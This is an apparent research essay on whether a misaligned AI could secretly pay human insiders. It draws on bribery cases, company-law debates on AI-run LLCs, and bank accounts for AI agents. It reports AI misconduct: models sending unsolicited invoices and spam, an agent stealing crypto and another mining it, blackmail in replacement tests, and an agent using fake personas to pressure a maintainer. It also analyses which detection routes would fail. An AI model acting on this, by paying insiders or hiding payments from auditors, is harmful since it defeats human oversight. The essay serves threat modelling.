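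The Army officer may have known neither of these things when he wrote about Afghanistan. The payment to his wife's account is suspicious, but the statement includes no reason for it, and he had been told a plausible story about Korean clients. Moinian's stepdaughter is a clearer case of someone who may have known nothing. As far as the court record shows, she passed on thousands of dollars believing that her stepfather was a consultant. Watson's relative may also have known nothing, if the jobs involved real work.

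A consultant who thinks the client is an ordinary firm is of limited use, because they will usually hand over only what such a firm could ask for. A request for classified material would reveal that the client is something else. That may be why Yeo planned to reveal his employer and ask for secrets in the same conversation. The payer risks the insider refusing and reporting the conversation, but by then the insider has taken money and has a reason to keep quiet.

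Learning who was paying them did not deter Moinian or Mallory, but their cases don't show that it rarely deters people, because the court record covers only the few who carried on. Someone who recognises a spy, turns down the second assignment and calls the security office does not become a defendant. About 400 people sent Yeo their CVs, and many of them presumably never wrote anything for him.

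## How the schemes came to light

Roderick Watson took bribes for about ten years before a competitor complained about leaked documents. Customs officers found Kevin Mallory's undeclared cash within months of his recruitment. The OECD's 2014 study, which recorded how its 427 cases first reached the authorities, is still the best guide to which kind of discovery is more common.

| How the authorities found out | Share of all cases | Share where the route is known |
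|---|---|---|
| A company or person reported itself | 31% | 44% |
| Police, customs or similar agencies | 13% | 18% |
| Contact with another country's investigators | 13% | 18% |
| Media | 5% | 7% |
| A whistleblower went to the authorities | 2% | 3% |
| An international organisation, such as the World Bank | 2% | 3% |
| Reports of suspicious transactions | 1% | 2% |
| Other | 4% | 6% |
| Unknown | 29% | – |

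Only six of the 427 cases began with a suspicious transaction report, which banks have to send to the authorities, and one began with a tax audit. These routes are the closest to checking an insider's bank account, so the figures give little reason to expect such checks to uncover schemes. But the figures are more than a decade old, and suspicious transaction reports may have helped in cases that began some other way.

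### What lies behind a self-report

The OECD also looked at how companies in 137 self-reported cases had learned of the bribes. Internal auditors found them in 31% of these cases, and checks on a company before a merger or acquisition revealed them in another 28%. Whistleblowers alerted the company in 17%. In one case, auditors reported signs of corruption and recommended telling the authorities. The chief executive did not respond, and a whistleblower leaked the information to the press.

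Whistleblowers therefore helped expose roughly 7% of the cases, more than the 2% shown in the table. They alerted the company in about 23 of the self-reported cases and went straight to the authorities in about nine others.

A company that finds bribes has to decide whether to report them. The legal scholar Mike Koehler, quoted in *Empirical Features of International Bribery Practice*, wrote that companies disclose conduct that the agencies "in many cases, would never find out about". They often do this in the hope of a lighter penalty. Under a DOJ policy from March 2026, a company can avoid prosecution by reporting itself, cooperating fully and fixing the problem, if there are no serious aggravating circumstances. According to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Berko Trial*, a company may still qualify after a whistleblower has told both it and DOJ, provided it reports within 120 days of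 the internal complaint. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep paying an insider would have little reason to report itself under this policy.

### From the last bribe to the penalty

Cases concluded in 2013 took an average of 7.3 years from the last criminal act to the penalty, up from 4.4 years in 2009 and 1.3 years in 2004. Almost half of all the cases took between five and ten years, and the longest took 15. Many countries banned foreign bribery only around 1999, so their first cases had to involve recent conduct, which may explain part of the rise.

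Recent American cases suggest that long delays are still common, although a few examples can't establish an average. Scoular settled about seven years after its last bribes. Finkel pleaded guilty more than 11 years after the last alleged payment. According to Morrison Foerster, the BizJet manager Jald Jensen pleaded guilty 14 years after the company's settlement and was the last of four former executives to resolve his case.

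Asante Berko, a former Goldman Sachs banker, stood trial more than nine years after the alleged scheme ended. A grand jury secretly indicted him in August 2020, British police arrested him at Heathrow in November 2022, and he reached the United States in July 2024. Berko argued that the delay violated his right to a speedy trial. The judge disagreed and found that the government had made "reasonably diligent efforts" to find and arrest him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Goldman Banker Berko Loses Bid to Dismiss US Bribery Case* (2025).

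The OECD measures these delays from the end of the bribery, so they don't include the years of bribery before that. An employer that waited for a conviction before acting could leave a bribed insider in place for a very long time.

### Siemens

Siemens, the German engineering group, kept paying bribes for years despite having auditors and compliance staff. In a December 2008 civil complaint, the SEC counted at least 4,283 bribe payments between March 2001 and September 2007, worth about $1.4 billion. That is more than 50 payments a month, averaging about $330,000 each. The count starts when Siemens listed its shares in New York and came under the FCPA, so it leaves out any earlier bribes.

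The largest share of the money went through business consultants and other payment intermediaries. In Bangladesh, for example, a Siemens subsidiary admitted paying at least $5.3 million through supposed consultants between 2001 and 2006 while seeking a mobile phone contract.

DOJ was more cautious in its criminal case. It identified about $1.36 billion in questionable payments and said that Siemens had intended $805.5 million of this, at least in part, as bribes to foreign officials. Even with the company's ledgers and cooperation, investigators could not determine the purpose of the other $554.5 million (41%), including about $341 million that had gone directly to consultants.

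Siemens pleaded guilty to keeping false books and failing to maintain adequate controls, but not to bribery. It settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations.

One public warning came in April 2004, when a judge in Milan barred Siemens from Italian public contracts for a year over bribes to managers at Enel, an energy company. Bribery elsewhere in Siemens continued for at least two more years.

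Swiss and Italian authorities pursuing their own cases eventually asked prosecutors in Munich for help. The Munich prosecutors also received an anonymous complaint. In November 2006 they searched Siemens offices and employees' homes. Siemens then approached the DOJ and the SEC, hired outside lawyers and accountants to investigate, and offered an amnesty to employees who came forward.

American officials could fairly say that Siemens reported itself, but it did so only after the German searches. Other companies in the OECD's large category of self-reports may also have come forward because someone had already found them out.

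### What the Berko jury saw

Berko worked for Goldman Sachs in London on financing for a power plant that Aksa, a Turkish energy company, wanted to build in Ghana during severe electricity shortages. Prosecutors alleged that Berko and several associates bribed Ghanaian officials to approve the project. According to the indictment, two Ghanaian consulting companies collected money from Aksa for bribes, and one issued invoices for fictitious services. The plant was real, and other banks financed it after Goldman withdrew.

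The investigation began with a person who approached the SEC and later helped the FBI. In April 2017 the FBI obtained a warrant to search Berko's personal email. In *Defendant's Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss the Indictment* (Boone, Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2025), Berko's lawyers objected that every direct reference to a bribe in the warrant application came from a confidential source, and that the FBI had neither vouched for the source nor confirmed the story.

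By their account, the source had described an agreement to pay about $40 million to two politically connected men. The indictment alleged a little over $700,000 in bribes, and DOJ said after the trial that it had proved more than $1 million. The source may have exaggerated, or may have described a plan that nobody carried out. Either way, the tip gave investigators a reason to read the emails, and prosecutors did not have to prove the $40 million figure.

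The source did not testify at trial. Prosecutors relied on other evidence, and the defence had an answer to each part of it.

| Evidence | What prosecutors presented | How the defence answered |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | More than 300 messages, some about paying officials | Nobody who wrote or received them explained them to the jury |
| Recording | A 2016 lunch at which Berko discussed payments | The FBI had suggested topics to the source, and part of the talk was hypothetical |
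| Testimony | A Goldman banker on the bank's unanswered questions | A bank can leave a deal over suspicions that fall short of proof |
| Bank records | Transfers from Turkey to the intermediaries, Berko and others | No record showed money reaching an official |

The emails indicated what the transfers were for. In May 2015, an intermediary sent Aksa an invoice for $1.5 million on the day a senior official signed the power agreement, and Aksa paid it later that month. An honest consultant with a success fee might have sent the same invoice. But according to one email from that September, which mentioned about $46,000, Berko had paid Parliament. In another, an associate wrote that an official was waiting for the "holy rain", which prosecutors said meant a bribe, as MyJoyOnline reported.

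Berko's choice of email account also suggested he had something to hide. In February 2016 he sent two messages 14 minutes apart. The first, from his Goldman account, was about ordinary business. In the second, from Gmail, he told the recipients to write to him there because Goldman monitored his work account, according to Compliance Podcast Network.

At the recorded lunch in London, the FBI's source asked about a former energy minister, and Berko replied that "KD got one million". The conversation moved between English, Twi and Ghanaian Pidgin English, so jurors relied partly on a translation. The defence also said the source might have hoped for a whistleblower reward.

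The best defence argument was that the intermediaries may have been running a scam, inventing demands from officials to get more money out of Aksa. If so, an email about a bribe proves only what the intermediary said. Nobody testified to having paid, received or seen a bribe, and prosecutors said the conspirators had used cash for the last step. But the FCPA did not require prosecutors to show that the money reached an official. The scam theory also explains little of what Berko said at the lunch.

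The jury convicted Berko on all three counts after just over three hours. It gave no reasons, so nobody can say which evidence mattered most. In October 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence as a whole allowed a rational jury to find every element of the offences proved. According to Willkie's *Federal jury finds former executive guilty of violating the FCPA* (2026), Berko had settled the SEC's civil case over the same conduct in 2021, agreeing to give up about $329,000, including interest, without admitting or denying the allegations.

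Goldman's own checks had partly worked. Its staff spent months asking about Aksa's payments to one of the consulting companies, and the answers did not match what the bank had heard before. Aksa's chief executive finally replied that the company had no time for the questions. Goldman, which prosecutors did not accuse of wrongdoing, withdrew from the deal and now uses it as an example in compliance training, according to Law360's *Shady Power Deal Used In Goldman Compliance Prep, Jury Told*. The bank's questions did not start the criminal investigation, which began with a person.

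### Whether the money or a person gave the scheme away

Reviews of financial records exposed about 92 of the schemes in the OECD's figures, by a rough estimate. That is 22% of all cases and 30% of those where it is known how the scheme came to light. The total includes about 85 cases found through internal audits, merger checks and similar reviews before a stock market listing, plus six found through suspicious transaction reports and one through a tax audit. The true share could be lower, because auditors sometimes act on a tip and merger checks include interviews, or higher, because some police inquiries may have begun with a strange payment.

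Detection in almost all of those 92 cases depended on someone with access to the books of the paying company or of one it was combining with. A bank or tax office raised the alarm in at most seven. If an AI left fewer witnesses and let no outside auditor see its books, the detection methods that exposed the most cases in the OECD's list would be the most likely to fail.

Some of the best-documented schemes ran for a long time before anyone exposed them.

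| Case | How long the known or alleged payments lasted | What first exposed the scheme or prompted an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | About 10 years | A competitor reported leaked bidding information |
| Bonny Island | About 9 years | A French criminal investigation |
| Siemens | At least 6 years | Swiss and Italian inquiries, and an anonymous complaint |
| Scoular | About 6 years | Not public |
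| Finkel | 5½ years | An investigation in Brazil |
| Telia | About 3 years | Swedish television reporters |
| Berko | Just over 2 years | A source who went to the SEC |

People who chose to speak up started the Watson and Berko inquiries and helped start the Siemens one. The reporters who investigated Telia did follow money, starting with who owned a shell company and what Telia had paid it, but they were examining the payer's deal rather than an official's bank account. The clearest exception is Mallory's case, in which customs officers found cash, not a consulting fee in a bank account.

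Payment records were much more useful once investigators had a reason to look. US prosecutors used bank records to follow Gulnara Karimova's money through seven countries and territories, and Brazilian prosecutors used them to describe years of transfers in the Finkel case. Records of an insider's income may therefore be worth keeping even if they rarely provide the first sign of a scheme, because investigators can use them to test an accusation from another source.

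### The schemes nobody found

All these figures describe schemes that investigators discovered. The court record would contain only discovered schemes whether investigators found nine in ten or one in a hundred, so nobody can calculate what share went undetected without an independent estimate of how many schemes there were.

How long the known schemes lasted might seem to offer a way round this problem, since a long run suggests a low chance of discovery. But it gives surprisingly little information. Suppose that every scheme stops after six years unless someone discovers it first, and that the chance of discovery is the same each year. Then:

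share never discovered = (1 − yearly chance of discovery)⁶

| Yearly chance of discovery | Schemes never discovered | Average year of discovery, among discovered schemes |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 38% | 3.0 |
| 5% | 74% | 3.4 |
| 1% | 94% | 3.5 |

The share of schemes that go undetected varies from about a third to almost all of them, but the discovered schemes look nearly the same in each row. A researcher with only the last column could not tell a fairly effective detection system from a nearly useless one. Real schemes also differ in length, and investigators discover some of them after the payments have stopped, which makes it even harder to infer how well detection works.

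The discovered schemes probably also differ in kind from the rest. In 60% of the OECD's cases, the company had more than 250 employees, and only 4% of the companies punished were known to be smaller than that. Small firms may bribe foreign officials less often because they do less business abroad. They may also get away with it more often, because they have fewer employees who could report it and no internal auditors. If they do, an AI that paid insiders through a small business might also be more likely to escape detection.

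The record also depends on where prosecutors look for bribery. By mid-2014, the United States had punished participants in 128 schemes and Germany in 26, while most of the 41 countries in the OECD convention had not concluded any cases. These numbers therefore don't show whose companies pay the most bribes.

Enforcement data also usually leave out bribes that firms quietly refuse to pay, so the data may make checks on payments look less effective than they are. The grain exporter CHS, for example, recognised a "re-inspection fee" as a bribe, but this became public only because of a wider case against the company.

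The known schemes do at least show that large companies with auditors, banks and compliance staff can make repeated payments for years without being caught, even though any one payment could have exposed them. Watson received money month after month, and Siemens made thousands of payments. Several years of clean financial checks are therefore only weak evidence that nobody is paying an insider.

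## Whether an AI could own or run the paying business

The companies in these cases had human owners, and at least some of their managers knew what the payments were for. For a misaligned AI to take their place and pay an insider without being stopped, five premises would have to be true:

1. An AI can control a company with a bank account.
2. It can obtain enough money.
3. It can bring insiders to an agreement.
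4. The payments will look like ordinary income.
5. Nothing else will expose the scheme in time.

The argument needs all five premises, so it can't be stronger than its weakest one and is probably weaker. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Multiplying may give too low a figure, though, because the premises are not independent. For example, an AI with a profitable business would have both money and a believable reason to hire consultants. The premises also describe only one route. An AI without a company might still pay an insider through a human ally, as Karnofsky imagined.

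An AI might control a company in several ways. It might run a company that nobody owns, manage one for a human owner, or handle the payments of a large firm whose managers don't know what some of them are for.

### A company with no members

An American limited liability company (LLC) has owners, called members, and an operating agreement, a private contract that sets out how the company makes decisions. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that an LLC can exist with no members and act on the decisions of software.

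In Bayern's scheme, a human founder sets up an LLC as its only member and has it adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular software system decides. The founder then transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the company and leaves. The company can still sign contracts, own property and go to court, but no human governs it from inside.

Lawyers mainly dispute whether the company survives the founder's departure. More than 20 states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern points out that the operating agreement can change this default. New York allows 180 days or "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia lets people form an LLC without members and sets no default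 time limit.

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that this definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for periods without members.

Scherer also argues that courts would reject the result as absurd, even if the text seems to allow it. Bayern asks in response what a court would do about it. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company. It is unclear what claim they could bring, or who should get the house if the court dissolved the company.

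Bayern's reading of the definitions is the more convincing one. But the statutes seem to allow companies without members for narrower purposes, such as forming a company in advance and finding its owners later, and a court could refuse to apply them more broadly. Nobody is harmed in the house example, and a court would have a much stronger reason to act against a company that had bribed a guard. Bayern accepts that the authorities could still sue, regulate or dissolve such a company. Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises, which is a reason to change the statutes but doesn't show that Bayern has misread them.

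Even if Bayern is right about the law, the company would need a bank account, and a bank has to establish who controls the company. A company with no members has nobody obvious to name. One cooperative human would solve that problem, and Bayern notes that a single member who leaves every decision to software gives it almost as much freedom as it would have in a company with no members. The arrangement is fragile, though, because that member could rewrite the agreement or take the money.

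It would be harder for an AI to run an ordinary corporation, because Delaware law requires directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026).

### Bank accounts for AI agents

In May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company on its own. According to ClawBank, as reported by CoinDesk in Nijkerk's weekly digest *The Protocol* (2026), Manfred had obtained a business tax number from the Internal Revenue Service and held a crypto wallet and a federally insured US bank account. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said Manfred could already convert more than 30 cryptocurrencies and move the proceeds into the bank account. Conder also said that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had formed its own corporation before.

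The claim comes from the people who built the agent. Forming a company is also different from owning it, since an agent can fill in all the forms for a company that a human owns.

ClawBank later said that two newer agents had gone further than Manfred by negotiating and signing a contract with each other. According to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract*, Conder gave them one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, and the agents themselves decided on a deal for a logo.

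Meow, a San Francisco startup, offers a similar service to paying customers. It launched banking for AI agents on April 8, 2026. A single typed instruction is enough for an agent to apply for a business account, complete the identity checks, issue cards, pay contractors and send invoices, according to the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*. In May, Meow added company formation in any US state. Its chief executive, Brandon Arvanaghi, wrote in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026) that each agent could have its own LLC, bank account and card.

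Meow's agents cannot move money on their own by default. The customer decides whether to allow wire transfers and sets daily and per-payment limits, and every action goes into an audit log. These controls protect a customer from an agent's mistakes, but a customer who sets generous limits and never reads the log gives the agent most of a finance manager's authority.

Financial firms disagree about how much access to give AI agents. *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Ant International introduced a business account that agents can use within set permissions. Some US banks and the broker Charles Schwab block Meta's Muse agent from moving customers' money. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, asked who would be liable if something went wrong, according to McKay's *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents* (2026). Wurster receives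 a weekly count of the agents Schwab has detected and rejected, which had not yet reached the hundreds but leaves out any agent that Schwab mistook for a customer.

Some payments avoid banks. Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe are setting up a foundation to govern x402, a protocol that lets software pay instantly without human involvement, Bloomberg reported in *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026). By early 2026, x402 had carried more than $600 million and had nearly 500,000 active AI wallets, according to the Miami Herald. Many of those wallets presumably belong to people who use agents for shopping or trading, so the number is weak evidence of how many AIs control money independently.

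The premise about control is therefore fairly strong if the account has a human customer, and much weaker if it doesn't. To pay a bribe, an AI would need only an account whose human customer does not check it closely. Meow's announcement addresses people who want an agent to run a business "while you sleep".

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, may create a legal form for companies that an AI manages. Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, described the plan in a Fortune commentary, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). An AI agent would run the day-to-day business of an "artificial intelligence company", which could own property, take on debts and be sued in its own name.

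Unlike Bayern's company, it would have a member, either a person or another company. The member would have to keep it adequately funded, and would be liable for its debts only after failing to do so or using it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law. The company would have to keep a log of its activities. A committee would decide which companies could take part, and officials could suspend them or ask a court to dissolve them. The programme would exclude banking and end after 30 months.

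Each company would also have to tell the people it dealt with that it was an authorised test entity. An engineer who received a consulting offer from one, and anyone who later read the contract, would know that an AI ran the client. The proposed company would therefore be poorly suited to paying secret bribes. A misaligned AI would have little reason to apply, at least while it could use an ordinary LLC with an inattentive owner.

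Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that if the United States offers no accountable legal form, AI-run businesses will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of courts. Such a form might persuade some honest businesses to choose Delaware, but a voluntary programme can't do much about a business that wants to avoid scrutiny.

The plan's critics worry more about the protection it gives owners. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* calls the liability shield a gift to systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. It also points out a conflict of interest: one of the plan's two proponents would help run the programme, and the other's firm is helping to design it. According to Jenkins's *Alternative Entities* (2026), the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether the shield would work at all. No such company exists yet, and legislators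 will probably see a bill in 2027.

### Whether an AI could earn the money

An insider's help can be cheap. Dickson Yeo paid at most $2,000 for a report on a cabinet member, and Korbein Schultz received about $42,000 in all. Even Roderick Watson's $7,500 a month came to $90,000 a year. The question is whether an AI could earn sums like these on top of its running costs.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models earned nothing. Each had 72 hours, a computer, an email address, a Stripe account for taking payments and a Meow bank account holding $300. They were told to make as much money as possible, starting immediately.

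| Result for all seven models | |
|---|---|
| Money at the start | $2,100.00 |
| Money at the end | $1,740.20 |
| Cost of running the models | About $2,800 |
| Emails sent | 2,797 |
| Genuine visitors to their websites | 11 |
| Revenue from customers | $0 |

Most of the models were idle most of the time, and Meta's Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours, but its first 20 messages got no reply. The only money received was $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid to itself.

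Two models sent invoices to people who had ordered nothing. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had set up a service that checked public software code. After its email providers blocked its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350, because Stripe would email them itself. In its reasoning, Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, then concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok sent $81 in unsolicited invoices for similar reasons. It had also collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them advertisements for a CV service. One person received up to three a day.

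Here too, the scheme came to light because recipients complained, one of them in a public forum. Bottleneck Labs then stopped both models and cancelled every invoice.

The lack of revenue is weaker evidence against the premise than it seems. Many honest human businesses earn nothing in their first three days, and the experiment included no humans for comparison. The instruction to start making money at once may have encouraged spam over slower work. Bottleneck Labs also cut two of the runs short, and developers have released newer models since. One small success supports the premise. Qwen persuaded a programmer to recommend its service publicly in return for a free check.

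The running costs give a rough idea of what a business would need. The models cost about $2,800 for 21 days of combined running time, or $133 a day each. At that rate, one model would cost about $49,000 a year. Then:

revenue needed = cost of running the AI + other business costs + payments to the insider

An AI that paid an insider $42,000 in a year would need revenue of about $91,000, before other business costs. To match Watson's $90,000, it would need about $139,000. Plenty of small firms earn that much, so a modest business would be enough. The estimate is crude because the models were idle for much of the time and a busier one would cost more, while falling prices would reduce the cost.

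An AI might not need to earn any money before paying an insider. The seven models' combined starting money would have covered Yeo's payment for the report on the cabinet member, and a human owner who believed in the business could supply far more.

An AI could also steal. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model had broken into someone's crypto wallet without permission and withdrawn the funds it needed to finish a coding task, as Wright reported in *AI Agent Hacked Into Crypto Wallet and Stole Funds, OpenAI Says* (2026). The model belonged to the GPT 5.6 family, as did the model that failed to sell web-page repairs. In March, a research team affiliated with Alibaba reported that an agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation during training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

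Neither incident involved a bribe, and OpenAI's model took the money for a task that people had given it. But both show that a model with no honest income may still get money. Theft and mining could attract attention, because theft leaves a victim with a reason to complain and mining uses computers that somebody else is paying for. Income from satisfied customers would attract less attention, but the seven models failed to earn it.

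### An AI inside an established firm

An AI that handles payments for an established firm would not have to form a company, open an account or find customers. Bayern observes that an algorithm can already direct some of a company's activities, as far as a contract allows, without controlling the whole company. If the firm lets an AI choose consultants, approve their invoices and pay them, the premises about control and money are both largely met.

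The payments could also be a tiny share of the firm's spending. A $20,000 consulting fee is 0.02% of the budget of a company that spends $100 million a year on outside services. Siemens made far larger payments than that for years.

A large firm has internal auditors, outside accountants and employees who may wonder what a consultant does. Reviews of company records exposed about a fifth of the OECD's cases. A small business with one inattentive owner would avoid most of these reviews, but it would have less money and fewer reasons to hire specialists.

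Bribes brought Telia revenue and saved Scoular money, so some of their managers had reasons to protect the arrangement. An AI that used a firm's money for its own purposes would instead be taking from its employer, so a manager who noticed the payments would gain nothing by hiding them, except perhaps to avoid embarrassment over having trusted the AI. Although an established firm supports the premises about control and money, it therefore makes the premise about avoiding exposure harder to defend.

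This also depends on whether people still look at the payments. Goldman Sachs withdrew from the Ghana deal because its staff kept asking questions. If the same AI selected the consultant, wrote the description of the work and answered the auditor's questions, the firm would appear to have several checks, but they would all rely on information from that AI.

### Who answers for a payment nobody understood

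Suppose a user tells an AI to expand a consulting business, and the AI decides on its own to pay a data-centre engineer for access to the server hall. Prosecutors could charge the engineer, who knows what the payment is for. But they might have nobody to charge with paying the bribe, because the user intended nothing illegal.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines this problem for AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people. Agents can hire through freelance websites if a user gives them login or payment details. One website, RentAHuman, exists for agents to hire people. In February 2026 an agent used it to look for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona. Krook describes the site as experimental and notes that some users call it a scam, but it shows that an agent can advertise a job and a human can accept.

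Under the innocent agent principle, someone who unknowingly helps with another person's crime generally isn't guilty of it. The law holds the person who used them responsible instead. If an AI hires a courier to deliver a sham contract, the courier may be innocent, and there may be no guilty human directing the AI. The AI is not a legal person, and current law does not recognise it as having a guilty mind. Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

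An English case shows how a gap in criminal liability can arise. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a Replika chatbot encouraged him. The judge found that the encouragement contributed to the crime but reached no conclusion about whether the chatbot was culpable. Krook argues that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

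Existing law would close part of the gap for disguised bribes. An owner who suspected the AI of bribery and avoided checking could be wilfully blind, and a company listed in the United States could be liable for the false entry in its books even if no manager knew about it. But a private owner who never suspected anything would probably be careless at most, and carelessness is not enough to violate the FCPA's ban on bribes.

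Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge. People who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards would commit a separate offence that depends on intent. Developers would be liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. The case for making users liable is that they choose how much freedom to give the AI and can read its logs. The case for holding hired workers strictly liable is weaker, because they see only their own task. Such a rule might catch someone like Moinian's stepdaughter, who forwarded money she believed was consulting pay, unless courts read "common knowledge" narrowly.

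Arbel and colleagues would instead give AIs a corporate form, the "A-corp", that could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. AIs would run it, but the law would require identifiable humans to own it, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate unique to the company. A payment without the certificate would not legally count as the company's act. Investigators could trace a payment with the certificate to the owners, who could be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would not be enough.

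They also expect A-corps to give the AIs themselves a reason to obey the law, because an AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal and could lose them in a lawsuit. That could work for an AI that wants its business to last. It would work less well for one that needs the business only for a single act, such as getting someone into a server hall, because a fine would come after the money had served its purpose. In that case, it would be more useful to trace the payment to a human owner early enough for investigators to question the owner and stop further payments while the insider was still in the job.

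## Whether an AI could pay insiders without being noticed

A misaligned AI with a business and some money would still need an insider who agreed to help, a payment that looked like ordinary income, and enough time before anyone found out. The bribery cases are a good guide to what such payments look like and how schemes fail, but a poorer guide to whether an insider would agree to help an AI, because a human made the request in every case.

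### Finding an insider who agrees

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI that tries to win over staff at the company that developed it and uses it internally. The paper divides manipulation into persuasion, deception and incentives, which can be threats (coercion) or rewards (inducement). Bribery is a form of inducement, and the paper argues only briefly that it could work. AI companies attract very ambitious people, a small fraction of whom might weaken security in return for extreme personal gain, and the AI would not need many. It would talk to employees at every level, might learn about their private lives, and would not get tired.

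They also expect a misaligned AI to try manipulation, since people are often the weakest part of a security system. They cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. However, the test involved blackmail rather than bribery, and testers had set up the situation. In 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues thought existing models were unlikely to be able to carry out an advanced attack on real people. They noted that nobody had yet tested whether a model could manipulate people to reach a misaligned goal such as disabling oversight.

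An unplanned test followed in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project during a hacking evaluation. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It then created accounts for several invented people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

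A maintainer is an insider, and nobody had told the agent to deceive one, but AISI's account mentions no offer of money. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off some safeguards, and faulty instructions sometimes led them to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI cannot yet say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The incident makes it more plausible that an AI would approach insiders unprompted, but a single refusal is weak evidence of how insiders in general would respond.

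Experiments on persuasion cover far more people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. The newest model in those studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has since become more persuasive than experts in live conversations, which typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes. One of its studies involved requests for real donations to Save the Children. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) also found that AI-written appeals raised slightly more money than human-written ones.

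An AI would need an insider to act, not just to change their opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on behaviour, so studies that measure only attitudes are a poor guide to what an insider would do. Signing a petition is also very different from taking a bribe, because it is legal and free. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests whether people will commit money after talking to a model, but it covers public policy, finance and health, and none of these experiments asked anyone to betray an employer.

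*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested persuasion that people were not supposed to notice. The researchers recruited 3,160 people, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which would take someone from the middle to about the 51st percentile if opinions follow a bell curve. A single open conversation moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or to about the 64th percentile.

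The covert version had so little effect because the subject rarely came up naturally. An AI that wanted an insider's help might have the same difficulty. Hints dropped over months of friendly exchanges may achieve very little, but if the AI asks openly, the insider can recognise the request and report it.

Krook points out that money gives an AI another way to start the conversation. Strangers already take paid work from AI agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted 303 active public listings on February 20, 2026, on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people. Agents can search for workers by skill, location and hourly rate, and the site holds the payment until the worker finishes. An offer of work from an AI is therefore no longer strange. But a site for odd jobs attracts people with time to spare, so it may not reach insiders, who are valuable because few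 people hold the same post.

### People who refuse and report

Some of the people an AI approached would refuse, and some of those would tell their employer or the police. If each person makes that decision independently, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance that each person reports)^(number of approaches)

If each person reports with a probability of 10%, twenty approaches produce at least one report with a probability of 88%. The 10% is an assumption, not a measurement, and so is the number of approaches. A payer who needs only one insider can stop as soon as someone agrees. It may then matter more whether someone agrees before anyone reports:

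chance that someone agrees first = chance of agreeing ÷ (chance of agreeing + chance of reporting)

The last column of the table assumes that each person has a 5% chance of agreeing and that the payer keeps asking people until one agrees or reports the offer.

| Chance that each person reports | At least one report from 20 approaches | Someone agrees before anyone reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 83% |
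| 5% | 64% | 50% |
| 10% | 88% | 33% |
| 30% | Over 99% | 14% |

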